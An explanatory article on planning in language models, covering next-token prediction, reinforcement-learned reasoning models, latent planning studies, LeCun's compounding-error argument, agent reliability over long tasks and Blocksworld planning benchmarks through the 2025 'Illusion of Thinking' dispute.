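# Planning in language models, and whether self-supervised learning can supply it

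## What planning means for a language model

Planning means choosing present steps by using a model of their consequences to work out how they lead to a later goal. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Most of their training rewards them only for predicting the next piece, whereas a plan concerns what comes much later. Researchers disagree about how much language models plan, partly because people use the word "planning" for several different abilities.

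### Next-token prediction and reasoning models

The pieces are tokens: short words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is then a product with one factor per token, which Cornille, Moens and Mai (2024), in *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data*, write in the standard form:

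$$p(x_1 \ldots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

For the text "dinner is ready", the factors are the probability of "dinner" at the start, of "is" after "dinner", and of "ready" after "dinner is". This equation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any collection of texts, including texts whose writers planned every line. Writing one token at a time therefore does not by itself rule out planning, because the probability of the next token can depend on where the text is heading. Experiments are needed to determine whether training leads a network to compute that dependence.

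Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The network reads an enormous body of text and, at each position, predicts the next token from the true tokens before it (called teacher forcing). An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, to make the actual next token more probable. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the targets come from the text itself, so nobody has to label them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

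Developers then refine the result, and one of their methods matters a great deal for planning. In reinforcement learning the network produces whole outputs and a reward signal favors the good ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a simple version of it. A prompt told the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to write out its reasoning and then an answer. For each question the algorithm sampled 16 responses and scored each by fixed rules: was the final answer correct, and did the response follow the required format? It then compared every response with its group, by the formula

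$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ the size of the group. Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and four have the right answer. Each correct response then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the update makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less so.

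Although the reward did not score the reasoning itself, the responses grew longer during training and began to include checks of earlier steps and attempts at alternative routes. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model, and the text it writes before answering is its chain of thought. Unlike pretraining, this training credits an early step according to how the whole attempt turns out. However, it requires someone to supply problems with checkable answers, which ordinary text does not provide.

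### States, actions and search

Research on sequential decisions defines planning more exactly. The textbook chapter *State Spaces* defines a search problem by a set of states, a start state $s_0$, the actions available in each state, a function $T$ that returns the new state after an action, a goal test, and a criterion for a good enough solution. A state contains everything needed to predict the effects of an action and to tell whether the goal has been reached. The problem is to find actions $a_0, \ldots, a_{k-1}$ such that the states $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$ end in an $s_k$ that passes the goal test.

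A cook wants dinner on the table at seven. The chicken needs 80 minutes in the oven and stays hot under foil for up to an hour. The gratin needs 40 minutes in the oven and has to go straight to the table. The rice takes 20 minutes on the hob and should also be fresh. The oven holds one dish. A state is the time together with the condition and place of each dish. The actions are putting a dish in the oven, taking it out, starting the rice and waiting.

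A cook who wants dinner ready at 7:00 can work backward from that time to decide what to do first. The gratin must come out at 7:00, so it goes in at 6:20. The chicken has to be out of the oven by then, so it goes in at 5:00. The rice starts at 6:40.

A cook who always does whatever looks best at the moment puts the gratin in first, at 5:00, because it cooks faster. It comes out at 5:40, and the chicken goes in next and is done at 7:00. The oven is always in use and each choice looks reasonable, but by 7:00 the gratin has been cooling for 80 minutes. The cook's mistake was putting the gratin in first, and it becomes apparent only when it is too late to fix.

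The planning cook avoids this by search, which means trying out sequences of actions in a representation of the kitchen before touching the oven. Search needs something that predicts what each action would do. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto call any such predictor a model of the environment. They define planning as any computation that uses such a model to create or improve a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A predictor learned from data is usually called a world model. The number of steps a plan covers is its horizon.

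Longer plans are harder to find because the number of possible orderings grows rapidly with the number of steps. Two oven dishes can be cooked in two orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Geffner and Bonet note in *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning* that planning problems in compact form are intractable in the worst case under all the usual models. Practical planners therefore rely on shortcuts, such as working backward from the goal.

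*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compared ways of choosing steps on two sets of questions whose answers lie several links away in a store of facts. One method took the best-scoring next step each time. Another, beam search, kept several partial paths but still scored them one step at a time. The accuracy of both fell quickly as the questions required more steps, because they often picked steps that scored well at first but did not lead to the answer. The accuracy of a method that looked ahead before scoring fell more slowly. The paper concludes that planning cannot be reduced to step-wise reasoning. That holds if "reasoning" means picking the best-looking step each time, but a reasoning model that writes down an option, follows it for a few lines and abandons it is already doing some looking ahead.

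*From Tokens to States* (2026) fits a language model itself into this scheme by treating the text so far as the state, the choice of the next token as the action, and the appending of that token as the transition. The fit is exact but not very informative. Appending "put the gratin in first" has a predictable effect on the text but leaves open whether the gratin is hot at seven. The paper points out that all the content is in the network's choice of tokens, so one network acts as both simulator and agent. If a language model has a model of the kitchen, it is somewhere in the weights, mixed with everything else the network has learned about how people write.

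### Plan-like text, working plans and execution

Cookbooks and blogs contain thousands of timetables with lines like "5:00, gratin into the oven." A language model that has learned their form can write another that looks like a plan, whether or not following it would get the dishes done on time, so a fluent timetable is weak evidence that the model planned the meal.

Finding a plan that works is harder, but the result is easier to check. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) gives the usual criteria for problems without chance: every action must be valid in the state where it occurs, the sequence must end in a goal state, and the best plan is the shortest one that meets both conditions. A simple program can check the first two criteria by running the actions one by one.

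Carrying out a plan is another separate ability, and people easily mistake failures of execution for failures of planning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested execution alone by giving models the plan, so that they had nothing to decide. The models received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common English words. In each turn they got a word, had to look up its number and had to add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even the best, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

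Part of this is plain arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently, and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with success rate $s$ is about

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% accuracy, about 693. In experiments, models did worse than this calculation predicts, because they made more errors when the preceding text contained their earlier ones. Reasoning models did not show this effect. When given several steps to do in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four without a chain of thought, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed more than 100.

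The gap also appears when the model writes the plan itself. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are language models that act through software tools, on household simulations, web tasks and programming. Each model wrote a plan and then acted with the plan in view, but was not forced to follow it. A run passed if a rule-based checker found the declared steps in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. Depending on the model, 12% to 25% of runs passed on the programming tasks, and 42% to 68% passed on one of the two web benchmarks. Models followed longer plans much less often than short ones.

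When Oota and colleagues replaced the free-running loop with software built around the declared type of plan, success rose from 0.48 to 0.92 on the household tasks and from 0.36 to 0.44 on the programming tasks. Some of the gain may come from having more tries rather than from following the declared type of plan, because search, the type that did best on the household tasks, carries out several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result.

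### Written and latent planning

A language model could plan in two places. Written planning happens in text the model produces, such as a chain of thought, which anyone can read. Latent planning happens in the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and is not visible in the text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes latent planning as internal representations of future output that shape what the model writes and that behavioral tests alone cannot reveal.

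*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two causal conditions for latent planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words that come before, so that the planned word fits. Decoding future words from a model's activations is not enough to show planning, because networks carry information that they never use, and because a system can be predictable without planning. For example, an observer could probably decode the later outputs of a system that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 from its internal state, although the system plans nothing.

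Their simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". The model has to write "a" or "an" before it writes the noun. If an internal representation of *accountant* makes it choose "an", both conditions hold. The conditions probably do not both hold in "The capital of Texas is Austin". A network may well represent *Austin* as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation may cause the later word, but the network would have written "is" anyway.

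A model can do one of these kinds of planning without the other. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether the final answer could be read from a model's activations at successive points in its chain of thought. On tasks that need many exact steps, such as deciding whether a count is odd or even, early readings were close to chance and became stable only near the end. On some other tasks, early readings gave a rough signal of the answer, which the paper attributes to pattern matching. A decoding study cannot establish causation, but these results suggest that on tasks with many exact steps, the model does most of the reasoning as it writes.

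### Tests of robust planning

A language model may produce a correct plan by searching for it or by recalling it, and one success is rarely enough to determine which. Testing the model on altered versions of the problem gives better evidence.

The mildest change is to replace names such as "chicken", "gratin" and "oven" with meaningless strings while keeping every duration and constraint. The same schedules still work and search still finds them, but a system that matched the words to remembered timetables can no longer do so. Researchers often apply this test to Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, written in a formal notation called PDDL. The renamed version is called an obfuscated domain. The test is fair only if the problem statement gives all the rules, because familiar names also carry legitimate information, such as the fact that gratins go cold.

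A second test is to make the problem longer. A model is far less likely to have memorized solutions to long problems than to short ones, because the number of possible sequences grows so fast with length. But longer plans also leave more room for slips. At 99% accuracy per step, only about 37% of hundred-step plans are free of errors, even if the method is sound. A gradual decline in the success rate may therefore be a failure of execution, and the errors have to be examined to tell slips from bad choices.

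Unfamiliar rules are a harder test than new names because they change the structure of the problem. Suppose the oven loses half its heat whenever the hob is on. The cook can't find a timetable for that kitchen in a cookbook and has to derive one from the rule. A system that solves this kind of problem has at least used the stated consequences of its actions, which is the part of planning that is hardest to imitate by recall.

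Latent planning needs a separate test because the plan does not appear in the text. The experimenter alters the suspected representation of the plan and observes how the model's output changes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) subtracts the representation from the network's internal state at one position, lets the model continue writing from there, and checks whether the later word changes. Evidence of backward planning also requires the words in between to change in a way that suits the goal. *What's the plan?* (2026) likewise requires both changes as evidence of planning.

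Hanna and Ameisen ran such a test on the accountant sentences. Setting the features for the planned noun to zero hurt performance in models that had correctly chosen "an". Multiplying those features by five improved performance sharply in cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a". Neither change had much effect on sentences where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the more common article and a model can produce it by default. When they repeated the interventions on randomly chosen features, zeroing occasionally hurt performance too, but boosting never helped.

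## Why planning is expected to become central

The usual case for planning starts from tasks in which a good early step looks bad on its own. *AI chatbots are bad at planning, but this could soon change* (The Conversation, 2024), by a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, gives the example of a driver who joins a slow queue to get onto a motorway and move faster later. Text can have the same structure. The budget on page two of a grant proposal has to pay for the work described on page nine, and a writer who has not decided what the work will be can only guess at the figure. A language model that writes one word at a time may commit to a budget that does not fit any sensible plan of work.

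Cornille and colleagues likewise count writing a coherent article among the tasks that require planning. It is less clear how much of a long text requires it. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter observed that documents tend to become more modular as they grow, with each section depending less on what came before. Writing a travel guide city by city takes little foresight, unlike writing a proof line by line. Length probably matters mainly because it gives early choices more opportunities to constrain later ones.

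### LeCun's compounding-error argument

Another argument is about accuracy. Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture he gave as a leading AI scientist at Meta, pictured all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer out of the smaller tree. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

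$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

This is the same calculation that gave an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A model with 99.9% accuracy gets all of 1,000 tokens, about a page and a half of English, right 37% of the time. A model with 99% accuracy does so about once in 23,000 attempts.

LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in his slide. In 2023 posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can reduce $e$ but denied that it can eliminate the problem. The redesign he proposes would use a learned world model to search for a sequence of actions that meets an objective, so the system could discard a bad branch before acting on it.

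The formula is correct if $e$ is constant, so the dispute is about $e$. Suppose a model writes a wrong digit and corrects it two lines later. By LeCun's definition, that digit did not take the answer out of the correct tree, since a correct ending was still within reach. So $e$ must be the rate of errors the model never repairs, which may be far lower than the rate of errors a reader would notice. This rate may also change over the course of the answer. The probability of success is then a product of different factors $(1-e_i)$, and if the $e_i$ shrink fast enough, the product does not approach zero, however long the answer becomes.

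### Can the model repair its errors?

Some participants in the LessWrong discussion thought that written reasoning refutes LeCun's argument outright. A model can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so its chance of being wrong can go down as the text gets longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check its earlier steps in this way.

A defender of LeCun replied with a different argument. If a model's probabilities differ at all from those of human writing, then as a typical text from the model gets longer, it becomes exponentially less probable by the standard of human writing. The model therefore ends up continuing texts unlike any it saw in training, which it never learned to do. Another participant objected that a text can be improbable and still make sense, which seems right. But the defender's argument leads to the useful prediction that models should recover well from grammatical slips,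 because the internet is full of slips followed by correct text, and poorly from mistakes in kinds of writing whose authors remove them before publishing. The defender gave scientific papers as an example.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, accumulated errors as it generated longer text. The paper attributes this to exposure bias, which arises because the model is given only real preceding text in training but has to continue its own text in use. Perplexity, the standard measure of prediction quality, did not capture the accumulation because it averages the error per step.

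*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyzes the same mechanism mathematically. It measures the distance between the model's output and the correct one in a way that can never shrink as the two sequences grow, so no later token can undo an earlier error. This measure suits tasks that require one exact sequence, but for a chain of thought that ends in a checkable answer, it rules out by assumption the error correction that LeCun's critics point to.

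### Are the errors uniform?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues argued in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that reliability over long texts depends on a handful of decision points rather than on the average token. Most tokens finish a word or phrase that the earlier text has already determined. If the number of decisions grows more slowly than the number of tokens, reliability falls more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts, and if that number stops growing, reliability stops falling. This weakens the claim that long answers are bound to fail, but if anything it strengthens the case for planning, because the few tokens that matter are the ones where the model chooses the direction of the text.

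The decline can also be steeper than exponential. LeCun's slide cites a 2023 study by Dziri and colleagues in which accuracy on multiplication problems was 59% with three-digit numbers and 4% with four-digit ones. No single error rate per operation can produce both figures. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) reexamined that study and four others that people often cite for steep decay with length. It concludes that accuracy depends on the structure of the task, such as how many intermediate results rely on one another, and that length matters only where it makes that structure larger.

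*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) separated the components of a long run and found something similar. Models had to process a stream of records, recognize ones they had already seen and keep a count. Errors in recognizing duplicates rose with the length of the run, mostly when the earlier record was far back, but the counter made no errors.

For agents, researchers have tested the constant-error assumption on data from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long they take humans. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. If so, tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as tasks it completes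 half the time. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that they were between a sixth and a quarter as long.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant rate because an analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. But Zhao showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that such curves cannot establish this. Suppose the risk of failure at each step is 5% in half of all tasks and 0.1% in the other half. After a hundred steps, nearly every run on the riskier tasks has failed, so the average risk among surviving runs is close to 0.1%, even though the risk never changed within any task.

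Running the same task repeatedly helps to separate the two explanations, because agreement between runs shows how much the tasks differ. Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in the earlier of two data releases, the results suggested a rising risk, but only under assumptions that the data cannot verify. Nobody has yet shown that agents become less likely to make an error as a task goes on.

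### Small gains and long executions

By the same formula, small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model completes. When the error rate $e$ is small, the length a model completes half the time is about $0.69/e$, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes that length ten times greater. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% does this, yet it adds less than one point to the score on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues called their paper *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* because progress that looks slow on short tests can be fast when measured by the length of task a model completes.

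Errors are also not independent, since models make more mistakes after earlier ones. To separate this effect from that of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers in their adding task with artificial ones containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured its accuracy at the hundredth turn. With an entirely correct history, non-reasoning models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, so at that size the earlier mistakes, not the length of the text, caused the loss of accuracy. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may direct a model toward completing the task rather than continuing whatever pattern it sees, or that the model may benefit because its earlier chains of thought are no longer in its context.

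They then measured how many additions a model could carry out in one turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and could not be corrected, GPT-5 could make only about one error per 9,750 steps to achieve this. The task is easier than most long tasks in one respect, since a model can add numbers in groups instead of one after another. Even so, these 2025 results are hard to reconcile with the idea that producing tokens one at a time sets a low limit on how many steps a model can carry out accurately.

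Outside checks can raise the ceiling further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, which takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves with 20 disks. They gave each move to a separate call of the model and sampled answers until one led every other by $k$ votes. If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and there is one wrong alternative, the right answer wins the vote with probability

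$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.99$ and a required lead of four votes, the system chooses a wrong move about once in 96 million moves, which gives it a 99% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Without voting, a model with the same accuracy would have a 50% chance of reaching move 69 without an error. The calculation assumes that the votes are independent, so the system also discarded responses that showed signs of confusion, such as a malformed answer. It completed the million moves without an error.

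Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting on whole answers helped only marginally. Voting on each move works better because it stops an error from reaching the next move. The token-by-token model inside the system is unchanged, so reliability did not require the redesign LeCun called for. But the researchers had divided the task into steps in advance, and Sinha and colleagues had supplied the plan. Both results concern execution, so the compounding of errors is a weaker argument for planning than it first appears.

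### Games and deliberate thought

Advocates of planning often point to Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion, chose moves by tree search, following possible continuations and using neural networks to judge the resulting positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, also learned from its own search. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes how a network learned to predict both the moves the search selected and the eventual winner, which made the next round of search stronger. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion.

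These programs searched using the exact rules of the game. The later program MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), had to learn its own model. That model predicts only the reward, the value of a position and the promising moves, because the search doesn't need it to reproduce the board or the screen. Mai, Cornille and Moens followed this example in *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling* (2024). AlphaGo uses a lot of computation to choose each move, and they wanted a language model that could also use more computing time to make better predictions, by considering possible continuations in an abstract form instead of word by word.

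Tests of MuZero complicate the analogy. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) removed or altered its search at different stages. In most environments, search helped mainly during training, by supplying better targets and more informative experience. Using search after training strongly improved performance in only two cases, small-board Go and a simulated task called Acrobot. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, search with the learned model did considerably worse than search with the true one, and extra simulations did not quickly close the gap. The learned policy may have helped partly by steering the search away from situations the model predicted poorly.

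Both difficulties are greater in language. Go has fixed rules and a winner, but nobody can exactly simulate how a reader or a negotiating partner will respond, and an essay has no final score. A planner that imagines many steps with an imperfect model can also accumulate errors, much as LeCun says language models do when they generate text. If the analogy between games and language holds, the MuZero results suggest that planning may be more useful for training a model than for searching before every sentence.

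The comparison with human thought comes from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, intuitive thought and slow, deliberate thought. Cornille and colleagues place the successes of self-supervised learning on the fast side and planning on the slow side, and LeCun also asks for machines that reason like the slow system. The comparison fits language models in one way, because they perform a constant number of computational steps for each token, however hard the question, as LeCun notes in his slides. It was more apt in 2024 than it is now, because a reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens for a hard question and a few for an easy one. It also leaves open whether deliberation needs a separate part, since the same network can produce both the quick answer and the long chain of thought.

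### Learning to plan from unlabeled text

Cornille and colleagues also argue that a planning method must scale to unlabeled data to matter in the long term. They write that recent progress in language models has come mostly from scaling up similar architectures, which worked because next-token prediction can use almost any text. They sort existing ways of adding planning into prompting, external tools and fine-tuning on task-specific reasoning data. All of these can raise performance, but none learns planning from unlabeled text.

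Mai and colleagues support this with evidence from neuroscience that people continually predict what they are about to hear or read and consider several possibilities at once. They take this to suggest that the ability to plan comes at least partly from unlabeled experience. The inference from prediction to planning is loose, since a listener can anticipate the end of a sentence without choosing anything.

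Reasoning models are the obvious counterexample to the scaling argument. Training on problems with checkable answers has made them much better at multi-step work, without their having to learn planning from unlabeled text. However, they start from a pretrained network, and checkable problems are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarce for writing such as biographies and policy memos. The argument of Cornille and colleagues is most convincing for this kind of writing, which has millions of finished examples in ordinary text but no automatic grader.

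### What laboratory leaders expected

In 2023 and 2024, people at the large laboratories spoke of planning as the next step. Joelle Pineau, then vice-president of AI research at Meta, told the *Financial Times* that her company was working on getting models "not just to talk, but actually to reason, to plan . . . to have memory". In response to rumors about Q*, a secret OpenAI project of late 2023, LeCun wrote that replacing token-by-token generation with planning was a hard problem that almost every top laboratory was working on, and that Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt, according to *The Conversation*. Over the following year, users mostly got reasoning models, which still generate one token at a time.

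By late 2025 the disagreement was about whether language models needed replacing. The Decoder reported a debate between LeCun and Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule applied at enormous scale produces complex abilities. He pointed to models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data and to internal pathways for mathematics that nobody had programmed. He saw no sign that the gains were running out. LeCun maintained that language models cannot truly plan and that machines need new architectures that predict abstract states of the world. He had announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to pursue that research at his own company.

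Brown thinks planning could emerge from better prediction, without a special module. The Olympiad results show that a general network can solve unfamiliar problems that take many steps. They are weaker evidence that prediction alone can produce planning, because the models that do best on such problems have also been trained with reinforcement learning and write long chains of thought.

Others would leave planning to outside software, with the language model translating a request into a form that a conventional planner can solve. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge the advantage of this approach, which is that a program carries out a formal plan without slips. They add that much reasoning is too fuzzy to hand over to a program, and that the model can fail to call the right tool. A scheduling program can time the chicken and the gratin correctly only if the model's translation includes the fact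 that gratins go cold.

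## Blocksworld and formal planning problems: from near failure to rivaling dedicated planners

The longest record of how well language models plan comes from puzzles written in a formal notation, which lets a program check every step of an answer. In 2023, the best model solved about one in eight of these problems. By 2026, a model solved more problems from a much harder set than the strongest dedicated planning programs did, although the comparison has several caveats.

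### A small problem and its obfuscated version

The notation, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), splits a problem into two files. The domain file defines the actions and the kinds of facts that can hold, called predicates. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The task file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal.

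In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block or unstack it again. The stacking action looks like this:

```
(:action stack
 :parameters (?x ?y)
 :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
 :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty)
              (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

To stack x on y, the hand must hold x, and y must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Afterwards x is on y, x is clear and the hand is empty. The parts with "not" remove facts that have stopped being true. A task with three blocks might read:

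```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (on c a) (on-table a) (on-table b)
       (clear b) (clear c) (hand-empty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

Block c starts on top of a, and b stands beside them. The goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. Either half of the goal is easy alone, but going straight for one of them spoils the other. A solver that starts with "b on c" picks up b and stacks it, and now a is at the bottom of a pile of three. One that starts with "a on b" moves c aside and puts a on b, then has to take a off again because b still needs to go on c. The shortest plan moves c to the table and builds from the bottom:

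```
(unstack c a)  (put-down c)
(pick-up b)    (stack b c)
(pick-up a)    (stack a b)
```

An obfuscated version changes only the names. The same action and task could become:

```
(:action vokt
 :parameters (?x ?y)
 :precondition (and (drell ?x) (mipso ?y))
 :effect (and (sarn ?x ?y) (mipso ?x) (tunoq)
              (not (drell ?x)) (not (mipso ?y))))

(:objects pol gid wex)
(:init (sarn wex pol) (hune pol) (hune gid)
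       (mipso gid) (mipso wex) (tunoq))
(:goal (and (sarn pol gid) (sarn gid wex)))
```

The last step of the plan is now `(vokt pol gid)`, and a planning program finds the same six steps in both versions.

### GPT-4 and the retrieval hypothesis

In 2022 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built PlanBench, a collection of planning problems for testing language models. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT models 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and logistics problems about moving packages. They mostly described the problems in English, translated the answers back into PDDL and checked them with the plan checker VAL. GPT-4, the best of the models, produced working plans for about 12% of problems on average across the domains.

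Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems. It solved one when the researchers replaced the names with misleading words, and none when they used random strings instead. Adding a worked example raised these results to 26 and 12, both under 5%.

The researchers concluded that the models relied mainly on pattern matching and had not formed an internal model of the problem from the prompt. Two other results supported this conclusion. Accuracy on problems that an earlier GPT model had solved fell further when the researchers swapped the worked example for a different one. Even after they trained GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, it solved only about 20% of the test set.

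Valmeekam and colleagues divided planning into two parts: knowing which actions exist and what they do, and ordering those actions so that no step interferes with another. Language models have an advantage at the first part because they are trained on much of the web. The researchers argued that most reported successes of language models at planning, such as wedding plans, required only the first part or were judged very leniently.

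Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*) later gave GPT-4 a dictionary from the strange names back to the ordinary ones. GPT-4 translates well between equivalent descriptions, so if it could combine translation with planning, it should have done nearly as well as on ordinary Blocksworld, but its accuracy reached only 10%. The group described language models as "approximate retrievers", which reproduce and adapt patterns from their training data instead of working out consequences.

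These tests leave little doubt that GPT-4 depended on familiar names, but they are weaker evidence that it was retrieving plans. A system that can search but easily loses track of what each arbitrary string means would fail in the same way, and a dictionary would give it more to keep track of.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and others described the group's remedy, LLM-Modulo, in which the language model proposes a plan and an outside program, the verifier, tests it. If the model starts the three-block task with `(pick-up a)`, the verifier reports that a is not clear, the software adds this report to the prompt, and the model tries again. The loop ends when a plan passes or the system stops without one.

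The 2023 experiments showed that rough plans can be useful. LPG, a planner that repairs flawed plans, needed fewer search steps when it started from a language model's plan than from an empty or random one. By 2024, an LLM-Modulo system had solved 82% of a sample of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of a set of logistics problems. Any plan that such a system outputs is correct, but only according to the verifier's rules.

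### The first reasoning model

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week. It solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, while the best non-reasoning model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6%. On the version with misleading names, o1-preview solved 52.8%, where no earlier model had reached 5%. The researchers also wrote a new version that used random strings as names, in case the old renaming was in o1's training data, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems.

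On 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, o1-preview solved only 23.6%, compared with 97.8% of the small problems. A constant error rate per step cannot explain this drop. The small problems needed plans of 2 to 16 steps and the large ones 20 to 40. The assumption most favorable to that explanation is that every small problem needed only 2 steps and every large one 40. Even then, the success rate on the large problems would be about 64%. Choosing the right steps probably became harder as the number of blocks grew. The researchers also suspected that o1-preview had a cap on its reasoning tokens, which may have lowered its score.

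Planning also includes recognizing when no plan exists. The researchers made 100 of the small problems unsolvable by adding a contradictory condition to the goal. The model identified 27% of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54%. On the version with random strings, it also labeled 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

Running o1-preview was also expensive, at about $42 per hundred problems compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds for each ordinary problem.

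The group, which had argued that language models can't plan, now conceded that o1 was an approximate reasoner, though still not a reliable one. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), they put o1 inside an LLM-Modulo loop in place of an ordinary language model. This improved o1's results further, and the verifier guaranteed that the plans it accepted were correct, which o1 could not do alone.

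### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A public argument began in June 2025 over whether reasoning models had changed anything fundamental. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The puzzles were Blocksworld; the Towers of Hanoi; Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap sides; and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be near a rival agent unless their own agent is there. They ran each model 25 times at each size and checked every move with a simulator.

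They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart V3. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones the reasoning models did better. Past a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini also fell to zero this way.

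The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but they began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though most were well below their token limits. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size when the prompt supplied the algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so that the model only had to follow it.

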